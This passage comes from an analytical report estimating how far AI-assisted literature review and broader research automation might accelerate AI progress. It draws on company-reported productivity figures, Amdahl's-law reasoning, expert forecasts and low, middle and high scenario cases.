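Literature review would be a small part of any such loop. By Amdahl's law, the time saved by speeding it up soon reaches a limit, so further compounding would have to come from better choices of ideas and experiments. Some of those gains are limited too. Cunningham and his co-authors give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, no discovery in the literature can more than double the kernel's efficiency.

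### Speed-ups that AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how AI affects their research as a whole. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Anthropic surveyed 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. Its August 2026 Risk Report gives a more recent judgement, according to Benzinga's news report *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

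| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Lines, whatever their value |
| Median estimate by Anthropic research staff | 4 times | Their own output with AI compared with none |
| METR survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4–2 times | Self-reported productivity |
| Anthropic's research, August 2026 | Less than 2 times | The company's judgement of its overall pace |
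| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time, whether productive or not |

None of these figures isolates literature review from coding, analysis and other work, so they give only a rough idea of how large its contribution might be. They are also smaller for measures closer to research progress. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it expects the true gain in March was somewhat below its staff's estimate. METR's earlier research showed that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

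Research can speed up less than twofold even when each person gets four times as much done. As an illustration, if people's work takes up half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the other half, making the work four times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

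Agents have done much better on some well-defined research problems. Anthropic asked a group of them to find a way to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A laboratory that solves such problems four times as often may therefore not improve its best model four times as fast.

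### Forecasts for much greater automation

In the Forethought interviews, held in March 2024, five researchers considered what would happen if AI took over all the work of an AI company's researchers. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much intellectual labour. Its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers estimated that progress might be between two and 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were.

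Under Amdahl's law, if 900 times as much labour only doubles the pace, half of the process does not speed up with more labour. If it makes progress 20 times as fast, about 5% does not. Even the high estimate is far below 900, mainly because experiments take time to run. Forethought drew the five from its professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

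In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a May 2026 forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with those in the METR study, because a system might build its successor without making progress three times as fast. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast.

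### Low, middle and high cases

The cases combine these estimates for a capability that would otherwise arrive in three years, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year. They differ in how many useful ideas remain in the literature and in what happens to the time researchers save.

| Case | One-off gain in efficiency | Effect on later research | Arrives earlier by | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
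| Low | 1.05 times | None | 0.2 months | The leading companies already know nearly all the good ideas |
| Middle | 1.4 times | 5% more research effort | 1.7 months | About ten ordinary improvements remain unused |
| High | 3.7 times | Algorithmic progress 1.45 times as fast for three years | 10.4 months | One neglected idea is worth as much as the Chinchilla correction |

In the low case, developers find only one new idea, which improves efficiency by 5%. Computing power limits everything else, so faster reading just lengthens the queue of experiments. The capability arrives about a week early.

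The middle case starts with ten unused ideas that each improve efficiency by 5%. Together they would make efficiency 1.63 times as high if their effects multiplied fully. Gundlach and colleagues found that such improvements overlap, and allowing for this reduces the figure to about 1.4, which saves 1.5 months. Faster reading makes labour 16% more productive, but labour is only a third of research effort, so total effort rises by 5%, which saves another 0.2 months. If research instead stayed 1.16 times as fast for the whole three years, the total saving would be 3.5 months.

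The high case depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the literature contains a very large improvement that no leading company uses. The second is that AI makes researchers' labour 1.16 times as productive and their choice of experiments 1.25 times as productive, and that the combined 1.45-fold speed-up lasts three years without diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power. Alone, the one-off gain from the improvement would save 5.8 months and the faster research would save 5.5 months. Together they would save slightly less than the sum, because a one-off gain saves less time when progress is faster.

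All three results depend on how fast AI would improve anyway. If developers stopped adding computing power and efficiency continued to triple each year, the middle case's 1.4-fold gain would equal 3.7 months of progress instead of 1.5. A self-sustaining feedback loop would make fixed growth rates useless for estimating dates. Such a loop would have to come from automating AI research as a whole, and literature review would play a small part in it.

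Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress for three years would save 10.4 months, the same as the high case. According to Benzinga, in August 2026 Anthropic did not believe that all its uses of AI together had yet doubled the pace of its research.
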